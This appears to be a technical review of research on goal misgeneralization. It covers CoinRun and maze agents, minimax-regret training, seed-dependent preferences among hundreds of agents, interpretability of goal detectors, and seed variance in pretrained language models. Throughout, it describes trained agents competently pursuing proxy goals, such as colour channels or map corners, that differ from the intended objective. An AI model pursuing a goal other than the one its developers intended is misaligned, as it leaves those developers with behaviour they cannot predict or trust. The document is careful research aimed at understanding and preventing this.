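A network's responses in training levels can also mislead researchers about its goal. An earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent found that the coin seemed to raise the predicted return. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved from its usual place, it generally no longer had this effect. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the earlier analysis, commented that the new levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, so some of the change may be due to unfamiliar graphics. He still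 agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

### How much variety removes a proxy

If the proxy and the intended objective sometimes call for different behaviour in training, the agent gets more reward for pursuing the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different proportions of levels. Placing it randomly in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomization reduced it further. A reader of the 2021 forum post estimated from its graph that 2 per cent had cut the failures to about a third, and noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as randomization increased.

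When the coin is misplaced in 2 per cent of levels, an agent that ignores it loses less than 2 per cent of its return, because it still gets the reward in the other levels and sometimes hits a misplaced coin by accident. This small difference in reward was enough to change the goal that agents learned.

Shah and colleagues varied the training differently, placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of each level. The agents also went for coins in the rest of the level, where they had never seen one.

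Varying the cheese's position in the maze was less effective than varying the coin's position in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. Agents generalized better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until it was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner. One possible reason is that a mouse that heads for the corner first still ends up close to the cheese, whereas a runner that jumps over the coin usually misses it for good.

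The length of training episodes can also affect which goal an agent learns. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid games, an agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster, unless it has a shield, which destroys the monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and picked up fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost the same as those trained on 200.

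The short episodes contained evidence against the proxy, because apples earned points and shields never did. But agents that preferred shields still did well in those episodes, so the evidence had little effect on them.

An agent's own success can also put it in an unfamiliar situation. Shah and colleagues trained agents to chop trees in a world that never resets, where trees grow back more slowly when fewer are left. While the agents were unskilled, chopping faster always increased their reward. Once they became competent, they usually cut down every tree and got almost no reward for a long time before they learned to leave some standing.

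### Training on the worst-case regret

Researchers can randomize the coin's position only if they suspect that it matters. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a way to automatically find "distinguishing" levels, where an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly on the intended one. In the maze, these are mostly levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

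Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose reaching the cheese gives a return of 1, with no discounting, and the cheese is outside the corner in 1 per cent of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. An agent that heads for the cheese but fails 2 per cent of the time on every level averages 0.98. The agent with the wrong goal therefore has the higher average return.

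Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\alpha$ be the proportion of distinguishing levels and $\varepsilon$ the most a trained policy's average return may fall below the best possible. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ in average return, because it plays all the other levels perfectly. Training may therefore produce such a policy when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. The theorem doesn't cover how often this happens, which depends on inductive bias and chance.

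They propose to train on regret instead. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

Minimax regret training is designed to minimize a policy's largest regret over all levels. The corner agent has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere, so its largest regret is 1. The clumsy agent has a regret of 0.02 on every level, so it does better on this objective.

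The guarantee has a short proof. If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any mix of levels after training. It cannot be pursuing a proxy goal that lowers its return by more than $\varepsilon$. If the agent can see only part of the level, perfect play may be impossible and the guarantee is weaker.

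Training on the worst-case return doesn't work, because the lowest returns come from unsolvable mazes, in which walls cut off the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a program select the levels with the lowest returns. For most training mixes, about 80 per cent of the levels it collected were unsolvable, compared with 18 per cent of ordinary corner levels. Agents trained on these levels rarely received any reward, and they did poorly even on ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has a regret of 0, since no policy could do better, so a program that selects for high regret leaves it out.

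In practice, the program stores levels on which the agent currently has high regret and trains the agent on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a simple version that only replays levels it has already met and a more advanced one, ACCEL, that also makes altered copies of them. The program also needs to know the best achievable return on each level. The researchers either estimated this as the highest return the agent had ever achieved there or calculated it exactly with a separate algorithm that solved the maze.

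They compared these methods with ordinary training in three grid environments that resemble the Procgen ones. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. The proportion of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent.

In the corner maze and the keys-and-chests environment, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, 1 per cent was enough, so the 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. All the regret methods learned the intended goal in the corner maze at 1 per cent, and some did so at lower proportions. ACCEL with exact regret learned the intended goal in all three environments at every proportion above zero.

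Longer training was a poor substitute for regret methods. In the dish environment, with 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal when it continued past 200 million steps. At lower proportions, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did worse than 200 million steps of most regret methods.

### Where regret training fell short

The regret methods failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because they have to sample such a level before they can replay or copy it. When the training mix contained none, the only method that prevented the wrong goal was a version of ACCEL that could move the cheese freely while editing levels. That version works only if its designer has already allowed the relevant part of the level to change.

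In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. When there are many keys and few chests, an agent seldom gets a high return by luck, so the highest return so far can be well below what is possible. The regret estimate is then too low on exactly the levels that would correct the goal. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) that current estimates miss challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. Their new estimate outperformed the existing ones, but the researchers evaluated general performance and didn't test for proxy goals.

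Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at 122 positions in one maze and found that some agents that had mostly learned the right goal still failed at particular positions. The method also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels it finds, which may be situations the designer never considered.

In the dish environment, the goal that agents learned also depended on how the input represented the dish. The network received the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and six identical grids for the dish. With only one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Each additional copy made the dish more prominent in the input and agents much more likely to pursue it, although the reward stayed the same.

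### Preferences after one or two training stages

The experiments so far compare one proxy with one intended goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured the preferences of 298 maze agents over many objects and tried to predict them from the agents' training. The training objects were crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings in black, red or blue. Each agent learned with PPO to reach one of them in 8×8 mazes, earning 1 point for success and losing 0.1 on all other steps. Many then trained in a second stage with a different target. Some stages also included a distractor, an object that did not affect the reward.

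Afterwards, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had pursued in training, and each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

Training did not require these preferences to be consistent, so an agent could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs.

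Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, and the cross was the strongest feature. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred other red objects to other diamonds, because the diamond is a weak shape. Black was the weakest feature, which Brown and Young connect with the maze walls also being black.

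The agents trained by Langosco and colleagues followed colour when it conflicted with shape. The two studies used different networks, pictures and colours, so there may be no general rule about which feature agents follow. According to Ramanauskas and Şimşek, part of the colour preference in the Procgen maze comes from how the image encodes colours as numbers.

Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross valued red more than before but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

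### The projection rule

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model in which each feature has a learned value. The list $\phi$ has a 1 for every feature that an object has and a 0 for the others. The list $w$ holds the learned values. The saliency matrix $S$ describes how strongly each feature attracts learning and how much one feature affects another. The value of an object is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

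The model treats training as a choice between reaching the target, which has value $v$, and reaching nothing, which has value 0. The probability of reaching the target is $P = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Training increases $P$ together with an entropy bonus of strength $c$:

$$J = P + c\,\bigl[-P\ln P - (1-P)\ln(1-P)\bigr]$$

The derivative of the bracket with respect to $P$ is $\ln\frac{1-P}{P}$, which equals $-v$. So $J$ changes with $P$ at a rate of $1 - cv$. In turn, $P$ changes with $v$ at a rate of $P(1-P)$, and $v$ changes with $w$ in the direction $S^{T}\phi$. Multiplying the three gives

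$$\nabla_w J = (1 - cv)\,P(1-P)\,S^{T}\phi$$

The gradient always points along $S^{T}\phi$, and it vanishes when $v = 1/c$. Training therefore starts from some $w_0$ and moves in a straight line until the target has a value of $1/c$. Writing the end point as $w_0 + k\,S^{T}\phi$ and solving for $k$ gives the rule

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/c - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\; S^{T}\phi$$

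Geometrically, this projects $w_0$ onto the plane of all value lists that give the target a value of $1/c$. A second stage projects the result onto another plane.

As a simple example, let $S$ be the identity matrix, so that all features are equally strong and independent. Let every value start at 0 and let $1/c = 2$. The agent trains first on a red cross. The target's value has to rise from 0 to 2, and the two features share the increase equally, so red and cross both end at 1.

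The agent then trains on a black cross. The cross already contributes 1, so the target's value is only 1 short, and black and cross each gain 0.5. Red stays at 1 because the second target isn't red. The table also gives the results for the opposite order and for training on both targets at once.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
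| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Both together | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |

After the second stage, the agent still values the red cross more than the black cross it has just trained on (2.5 against 2). In mazes with both, it would choose the red cross in 62 per cent of the episodes in which it reached one of them. If it had trained only on the black cross, the colour black would have a value of 1 instead of 0.5. This is an example of the path dependence that Hebbar and Hubinger described, in which learning one feature early removes the pressure to learn a competing one.

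In this simplified model, if the targets have no feature in common, such as a red cross and a black ring, the stages don't affect each other, so their order makes no difference. In Brown and Young's agents, too, order had strong effects only when the targets shared a feature.

The real features differed in strength and were not independent. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. By the projection rule, an agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross puts about two thirds of the value on the cross, while one that trains on a red diamond puts 56 per cent on red. These shares match the two agents' opposite preferences.

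### How much order and history explain

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler versions. The loss below measures how far the predicted choices are from the observed ones, so 0 would be a perfect prediction. The last column shows the loss when they fitted the models only to agents with one training stage and then predicted the choices of agents with two.

| Model | Loss on all agents | Loss on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
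|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, so an agent's earlier targets matter. Ignoring the order makes little difference when the models are fitted to all agents. Order has clear effects in pairs of agents with a shared feature, but these effects explain only a small part of the variation between agents. Brown and Young also suggest that the model may not yet fully capture them.

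The study covers one algorithm, one type of network and one kind of maze. Each agent had only one training seed, so the results can't separate the effect of the seed from that of the training recipe. Brown and Young argue that the many similar combinations of targets serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. This is partly true, since a chance preference in one agent should average out over many. But the 96 agents trained in two stages without distractors began the second stage as copies of only 12 first-stage agents, so any accident in one first-stage run carried over to eight agents.

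The fitted model gives a rough idea of how large the seed's effect could be. It uses only the training stages and has a loss of 0.151. Brown and Young also fitted separate feature values to each agent from its own choices, which can capture effects of its seed, and this lowered the loss to 0.125. If the seed acts through feature values, its effect can account for at most this difference, which also includes the model's own errors. A seed could also change preferences for particular combinations of colour and shape, which separate feature values can't represent. With a separate value for every object, the loss fell to 0.092. Determining how much of these gaps comes from the seed would require several runs of the same training sequence.

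## Goals that change with the seed alone

Ramanauskas and Şimşek isolated the effect of the seed by training at least 100 agents with each of a few maze setups, changing only the training seed within each group. In total, they trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. Their results are the most direct evidence so far that the seed alone can change what an agent pursues.

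### Rebuilding the maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the code and settings from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line. They found that the agent could not always see these objects. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64×64 for the agent. In a 25×25 maze, each square shrinks to 2 or 3 pixels a side, and a thin line can disappear completely. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible to the agent about half of the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time.

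If the two objects vanish independently, the agent saw both in only about 40 per cent of levels. It can't choose a red line it doesn't see, so its preference for the gem is weaker evidence about colour and shape than it first appears. The line and the gem were also slightly different yellows, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. An agent whose target often disappears may learn both to walk to the line and to search for it, for example by following the left wall.

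Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze. It always has 5×5 squares and no dead ends, so the agent never has to cross one object to reach the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, and in tests they let either object end the episode. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained this way also preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

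### Measuring preference and capability

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured capability and preference separately, on the same 1,000 held-out levels for every agent.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measure capability by average episode length. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent that moves at random takes about 96. The average can mislead when an agent fails on only some levels. An agent that solves 60 per cent of levels in 4 steps and gets stuck in the rest until the 500-step limit averages about 200 steps, worse than random, although it is fully capable on most levels. The researchers report that this rarely happened.

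They measure preference as the share of levels in which the agent reaches one object before the other. Even an agent with a firm preference doesn't score 100 per cent, because the other object sometimes lies in its path. To find out how often this happens, they tested an agent in levels containing a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line in about 20 per cent of levels, so they count 80 per cent as a full preference.

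The scale between these two ends is easy to work out. If an agent heads for the first object in a fraction $w$ of levels and for the second in the rest, it reaches the first object first in a share of about

$$s = 0.8\,w + 0.2\,(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.6\,w$$

A share of 50 per cent means that $w$ is one half. Such an agent may be indifferent and take whichever object is nearer, or it may have a definite preference that changes from level to level. The measure is the same in both cases.

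### The same agents in two tests

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, most agents remained capable and strongly preferred the gem, while several were just as capable but had no preference. This test alone would suggest that the training recipe produces agents that follow colour, with a few exceptions.

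They then gave the same 100 agents a green line in place of the red one. Most stayed capable, but many now preferred the green line, while others still preferred the yellow gem. Agent-3016 went for the green line and Agent-3472 went for the gem. Both were fully capable, and their training differed only in the random seed, which gives each agent its number.

Agreement between seeds in a single test doesn't show that the agents learned the same thing. The same 100 trained agents nearly agreed in one test and split in the other. So when Langosco and colleagues report that a behaviour was consistent across seeds, the agreement holds for the test they used, and the agents may still have learned different proxy goals.

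### Which colour channel an agent relies on

The explanation lies in the picture the network receives, which consists of three grids of numbers called colour channels. They give the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. A pure yellow pixel has 255 in red and green and 0 in blue, so an agent can find a yellow line by its red component, its green component or both, and it gets the same reward in each case.

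To make the choice as clean as possible, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with plain black backgrounds. Black is 0 in every channel, so a yellow line stands out only in red and green. Suppose that one agent uses only the red channel to find its target and another uses only the green channel. The objects that each could detect are:

| Objects in the test | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
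|---|---|---|
| Red line, yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line, yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |
| Red line, green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |
| Blue line, yellow gem | Only the gem | Only the gem |

When the agent can detect only one object, it should go to that object. When it can detect both, they are equally bright in the channel it uses and differ only in shape. An agent that responds only to brightness should then have no preference, while one that has also learned something about lines should choose the line. Preferring the green line to the yellow gem therefore probably requires both reliance on the green channel and some sensitivity to shape.

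The tests broadly fit this account. With black backgrounds, the results for a red line against the gem and a green line against the gem became much more alike, so the textures had probably caused the earlier difference. The game's textures are not evenly balanced between the three colours, which can make a line easier to find in one channel than in another. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they used both channels.

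Agents that preferred the red line lost some capability in this test, but those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the colours of the maze walls or of the mouse caused the difference.

The channel account also predicts that agents using the green channel should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line, because the red line doesn't show up in that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a straight line to these two preferences across agents and found that the first explained 56 per cent of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$, a correlation of about 0.75).

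The researchers had expected a closer fit. Sampling error explains little of the gap, since a share measured on 1,000 levels has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from agents that use the red channel. They can detect both objects in the test with the gem, so the channel alone doesn't determine their choice. But some agents contradict the simple account. Agent-8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. If it had used only the green channel, it could not have detected the red line. It seems to have learned both shape and colour, and to follow shape when they conflict.

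### A split that the colour channels leave unexplained

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralization, because the line stands out in only one color channel. But when they tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. The researchers write that they can't explain this.

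The gem and the yellow line both have a red-channel value of 255, so an agent that used only that channel could not tell them apart by colour. It would either be indifferent or prefer the line for its shape. The agents that went for the gem must have used other information, possibly the green channel. The target never contained any green during training, so an agent may have learned to look for red alone or for red without green. The second rule excludes the yellow line.

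Another test gives this idea some support. Agents trained on the red line chose it over a green or blue line in more than 80 per cent of levels, which is more often than if they had ignored the other line. They seem to have steered around the other line, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest they may have treated green and blue lines as walls. If some agents avoid green more than others, that could produce the split, but no one has tested this.

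Whatever the cause, the result shows that the seed can affect which goal an agent learns even when the target has only one colour component. A designer who chose a pure red target to avoid the problem with yellow would still have had agents with different preferences.

### One agent in 512

The largest group had 512 agents, all trained to reach a white line on a black background. White has a value of 255 in the red, green and blue channels, so an agent could find it using any of seven combinations of channels, compared with three for a yellow target (red, green or both). Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects, on 1,000 levels per pair, then searched the results for unusual agents.

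Of the 512 agents, only Agent-439 was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem, which matched the training target's colour, to a yellow line, which matched its shape. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 had no preference between a white line and a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel, the only one in which those lines differ. Agent-410 and Agent-1278 both very strongly preferred blue lines, but when the test had only a red and a green line, Agent-410 stayed capable while Agent-1278 lost its capability. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when each line had a single colour component.

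Agent-439 learned a different goal, since it reliably reached the object it preferred. Agent-2875 is largely a capability failure, which is easier to notice because the agent wanders instead of walking straight to the wrong object.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether similar outliers could exist among the most advanced AI models, where training hundreds of copies to look for them is infeasible. Their data can't show whether such outliers exist there, but can be used to calculate how many copies a search would need.

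### How many runs it takes to find a rare agent

One case in 512 is a weak basis for estimating a rate. The usual 95 per cent interval includes every rate that the observation doesn't make too surprising. At the lower end is the rate $p$ at which a batch of 512 would contain at least one such agent only 2.5 per cent of the time:

$$1-(1-p)^{512} = 0.025$$

This gives a rate of about 1 in 20,000. At the upper end is the rate at which a batch would contain no more than one such agent only 2.5 per cent of the time:

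$$(1-p)^{512} + 512\,p\,(1-p)^{511} = 0.025$$

This gives about 1 in 90. The estimate therefore spans a more than two-hundredfold range, and "1 in 500" is only its most likely value.

Finding such an agent is harder still with the number of runs that researchers normally use. If a type occurs in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a few values this comes to:

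| Share of runs that produce the type | 5 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs | 512 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10% | 63% | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 1% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 1,497 |

Five seeds are usually enough to reveal a split like the one between the green line and the gem, but they have only about a 1 per cent chance of including a type of agent that occurs once in 500 seeds. Repeating the experiment with 512 new seeds would miss that type about a third of the time, so not finding it again would not refute the original result.

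On one GPU, 1,500 runs take about 1,000 hours in the simplified maze and would take about 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years, in the original maze.

The calculation assumes that the type was defined before anyone looked at the results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead found their outliers by sorting the results and applying several clustering and outlier-detection tools to 22 measurements per agent. In any group of agents, some agent will be the most extreme on some measure. Agent-439's behaviour is real, since chance is unlikely to explain a pattern across 1,000 test levels, but the estimated rate of such agents is less certain than the interval suggests. Training a new batch of agents and counting those that match Agent-439's pattern would give a more reliable estimate.

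Rare types can also add up. Ramanauskas and Şimşek list ten unusual agents among the 512, one of which they consider almost surely a statistical artefact. The other nine make up 1.8 per cent of the group, so a batch of five seeds would have about an 8 per cent chance of including at least one. The total depends on how unusual an agent must be to be listed.

Supervised learning also has rare runs with unusual scores. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports the results of training an image classifier with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged about 90 per cent and ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 per cent. The author argues that computer vision researchers would widely consider a gap of that size significant, and warns that the extremes are highly unrepresentative of the model's usual performance. The experiment didn't test whether the classifiers had learned to rely on different features.

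### Later work

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a comparable number of seeds. The closest extension is Brown and Young's study of 298 agents. Its red, green and blue objects each use a single colour channel, and Brown and Young assumed that red and blue would behave alike as targets. Their fitted model is consistent with this, with strengths of 4.5 for red and 4.8 for blue. But they ran each training sequence only once, so the study can't show whether agents with the same history would split as the maze agents did.

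### A small maze and an artificial choice of colours

Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the maze is a toy environment. They suggest that it may not be varied enough for agents to learn any meaningful generalization, and they expect more complex agents to show a real preference between colour and shape. Photographs also rarely contain colours that use only one or two channels, so a camera-based system would seldom encounter a target that is visible in one channel and completely invisible in another.

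These are good reasons not to expect the same proportions in other systems, but weaker reasons to dismiss the effect. A richer environment gives an agent more evidence that could rule out a wrong rule, but also more features on which it could base one. Even the white line, which has one more colour component than the yellow line, allowed more ways to solve the task.

A related objection is that the split is an artefact of how computers store colour, and for the yellow line this is largely true. People perceive yellow as one colour, but the network receives it as two separate signals, and a different encoding might have removed the ambiguity. The change from textured to black backgrounds also shows how much such details matter. With grey backgrounds, where lines of any colour stand out in all three channels, the red and green tests no longer gave different results, although more agents lost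 capability.

But every network receives its input in some encoding, and designers rarely think about which rules that encoding makes easy to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that agents were more likely to pursue the dish when the input contained extra copies of it. The encoding of yellow can't easily explain the red-line experiment, because the target there had only one colour component and the agents still learned different goals.

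### Weights, levels and later accidents

The training seed in these experiments sets both the initial weights and the training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compare the weights to genes and the levels to an environment, but they didn't vary the two separately.

Retraining with a new seed normally changes both the starting weights and the levels, so it can change the goal whichever of the two decided the preference. The difference matters for prevention. If the weights decided the preference, a developer could look for good starting weights and reuse them. If the levels decided it, a larger or more balanced set might help.

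In the mazes with black backgrounds, the levels seem the less likely cause, because they differ in layout and in where the mouse and the line start, and none of this favours the red channel over the green. In mazes with textured backgrounds, the levels may matter more, because an unlucky set could contain more backgrounds of one colour.

That leaves the starting weights and the random draws during training, such as the agent's sampled moves. The draws can affect returns a great deal, since Bjorck and colleagues' robot agents had almost uncorrelated scores even when they shared their starting weights and first experience. But a preference for a colour channel may depend more on the starting weights than a score does, because those weights determine how strongly the network responds to each channel at first.

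A crossed experiment could show whether the starting weights determine which preference an agent learns. Training one agent on each combination of ten sets of starting weights and ten sets of levels would produce 100 agents and take about 67 GPU hours in the simplified maze. If agents with the same weights tended to share a preference whatever their levels, the weights would be responsible. If they agreed no more often than agents with different weights, the cause would be the levels or later chance events in training, and comparing agents trained on the same levels would distinguish between those two.

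### Whether a colour detector is a goal

An agent that walks to anything bright in the green channel may not seem to have a goal in any interesting sense. It has a detector and a routine for walking to whatever the detector finds. On this view, different seeds produced different detectors, and calling them different goals exaggerates the difference.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that attributing a goal to an agent is never objective. In their example, a mouse walks to some cheese. Its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it is hard to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. The maze agents are a simple case of this problem. "Reach whatever is bright in green", "reach a line that is bright in green" and "reach the yellow line" all fit every training level. Each new test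 pair can rule out one of these descriptions, but someone can always write a more detailed one that fits the tests so far.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°. We could say the thermostat has the goal of a 20° room, but we could also say a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such cases, many people ask whether the description is useful for understanding the system, an approach the paper traces to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The paper argues that usefulness also depends on a standard the observer has to choose.

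Even so, the maze agents pass any reasonable version of the test, unlike the thermostat. The thermostat's supposed goal predicts only output that one could have read off directly. Knowing that Agent-3472 goes for the yellow gem lets us predict where it will walk in new mazes, from new starting points. Predicting the same moves without mentioning a target would take a separate rule for every layout. Langosco and colleagues use much the same reasoning when they compare the agent and device explanations of a path. The tests still limit how precisely we can describe an agent's goal.

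Research on the internal workings of trained networks supports a modest use of the word "goal". In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. Halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers, and eleven of these grids track the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in those eleven grids with values recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, the agent's most likely move at a fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

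The detector in this network is therefore connected to a general route-finding ability, and changing the detector's output changes the destination. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes a similar division in an agent that collects keys. Its middle layers identified the current target almost perfectly, and later layers contained more information about which way to move. Adding the same number to every value in one layer switched the agent from taking the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials to taking the green key first in 94 per cent, and it could still find its way. Such changes put a network into states that don't arise in normal play. The thesis, like most of the experiments by Mini and colleagues, also examined a single network. No one has looked inside Agent-3016 and Agent-3472 to see whether they differ only in their detectors.

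Mini and colleagues also found that one agent can pursue more than one goal. Their agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice correctly in 82.4 per cent of about 5,000 mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek classed as having no preference may also have had preferences that depended on the layout.

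The objection is strongest when it concerns reinforcement learning in particular. If agents trained with different seeds recognize the target differently, the cause may be ordinary underspecification in image recognition. The labels would not favour any one colour channel if a classifier learned to recognize pictures that contain a yellow line, just as in Hubinger's example of the coloured shapes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention classifiers that relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies, or judged a skin lesion malignant because there was a ruler in the photo. They trained no classifiers on the maze pictures, so we can't tell from their results whether 100 supervised networks would have split less evenly than the 100 agents did.

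## How far pretrained language models agree across seeds

Researchers have often repeated supervised training on photographs and text with new seeds. Pretraining on text is the more useful comparison with deep reinforcement learning because, wherever there is data, the same predictions are best for every run. Runs approach those predictions slowly and unevenly, and the trained models can still respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

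### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the seed. The networks averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

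D'Amour and colleagues then studied BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times, training it further on labelled examples of a task. On one task, deciding which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, all 100 fine-tuned models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. They also measured how far each model relied on stereotypes, by correlating its gender associations for each occupation with the actual share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar values, so some of the difference came from the pretraining seed and remained after fine-tuning.

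The five BERT models already differed before fine-tuning. One test offers a nonsensical completion of a text, one that fits a stereotype and one that doesn't. The models differed more in how often they chose the stereotype than in how reliably they rejected the nonsense. Rejecting nonsense is close to BERT's training task, so this pattern is expected if pretraining makes the predictions it trains similar across seeds but lets other tendencies vary.

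### Twenty-five BERTs and fifty Pythias

Five pretraining runs are a small sample. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues released 25 runs of a smaller BERT with different initial weights and data order. They fine-tuned the models on standard language tasks and measured how often two models gave the same answer. On most tasks, agreement was above 90 per cent, and using a different pretraining seed lowered it by only one or two percentage points.

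The gap was larger on a test of whether models use repeated words as a shortcut when judging if one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a second sentence that repeats the words of the first usually does follow, but in the test it doesn't. In an invented example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer". Models from the same pretraining run agreed on 88 per cent of these pairs, and models from different runs agreed on 82 per cent. Accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

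Today's chatbots are built on models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word), whereas BERT fills in missing words. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained ten runs of next-token models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run took 143,000 steps of about two million tokens. The seed set the initial weights and which texts went into each step.

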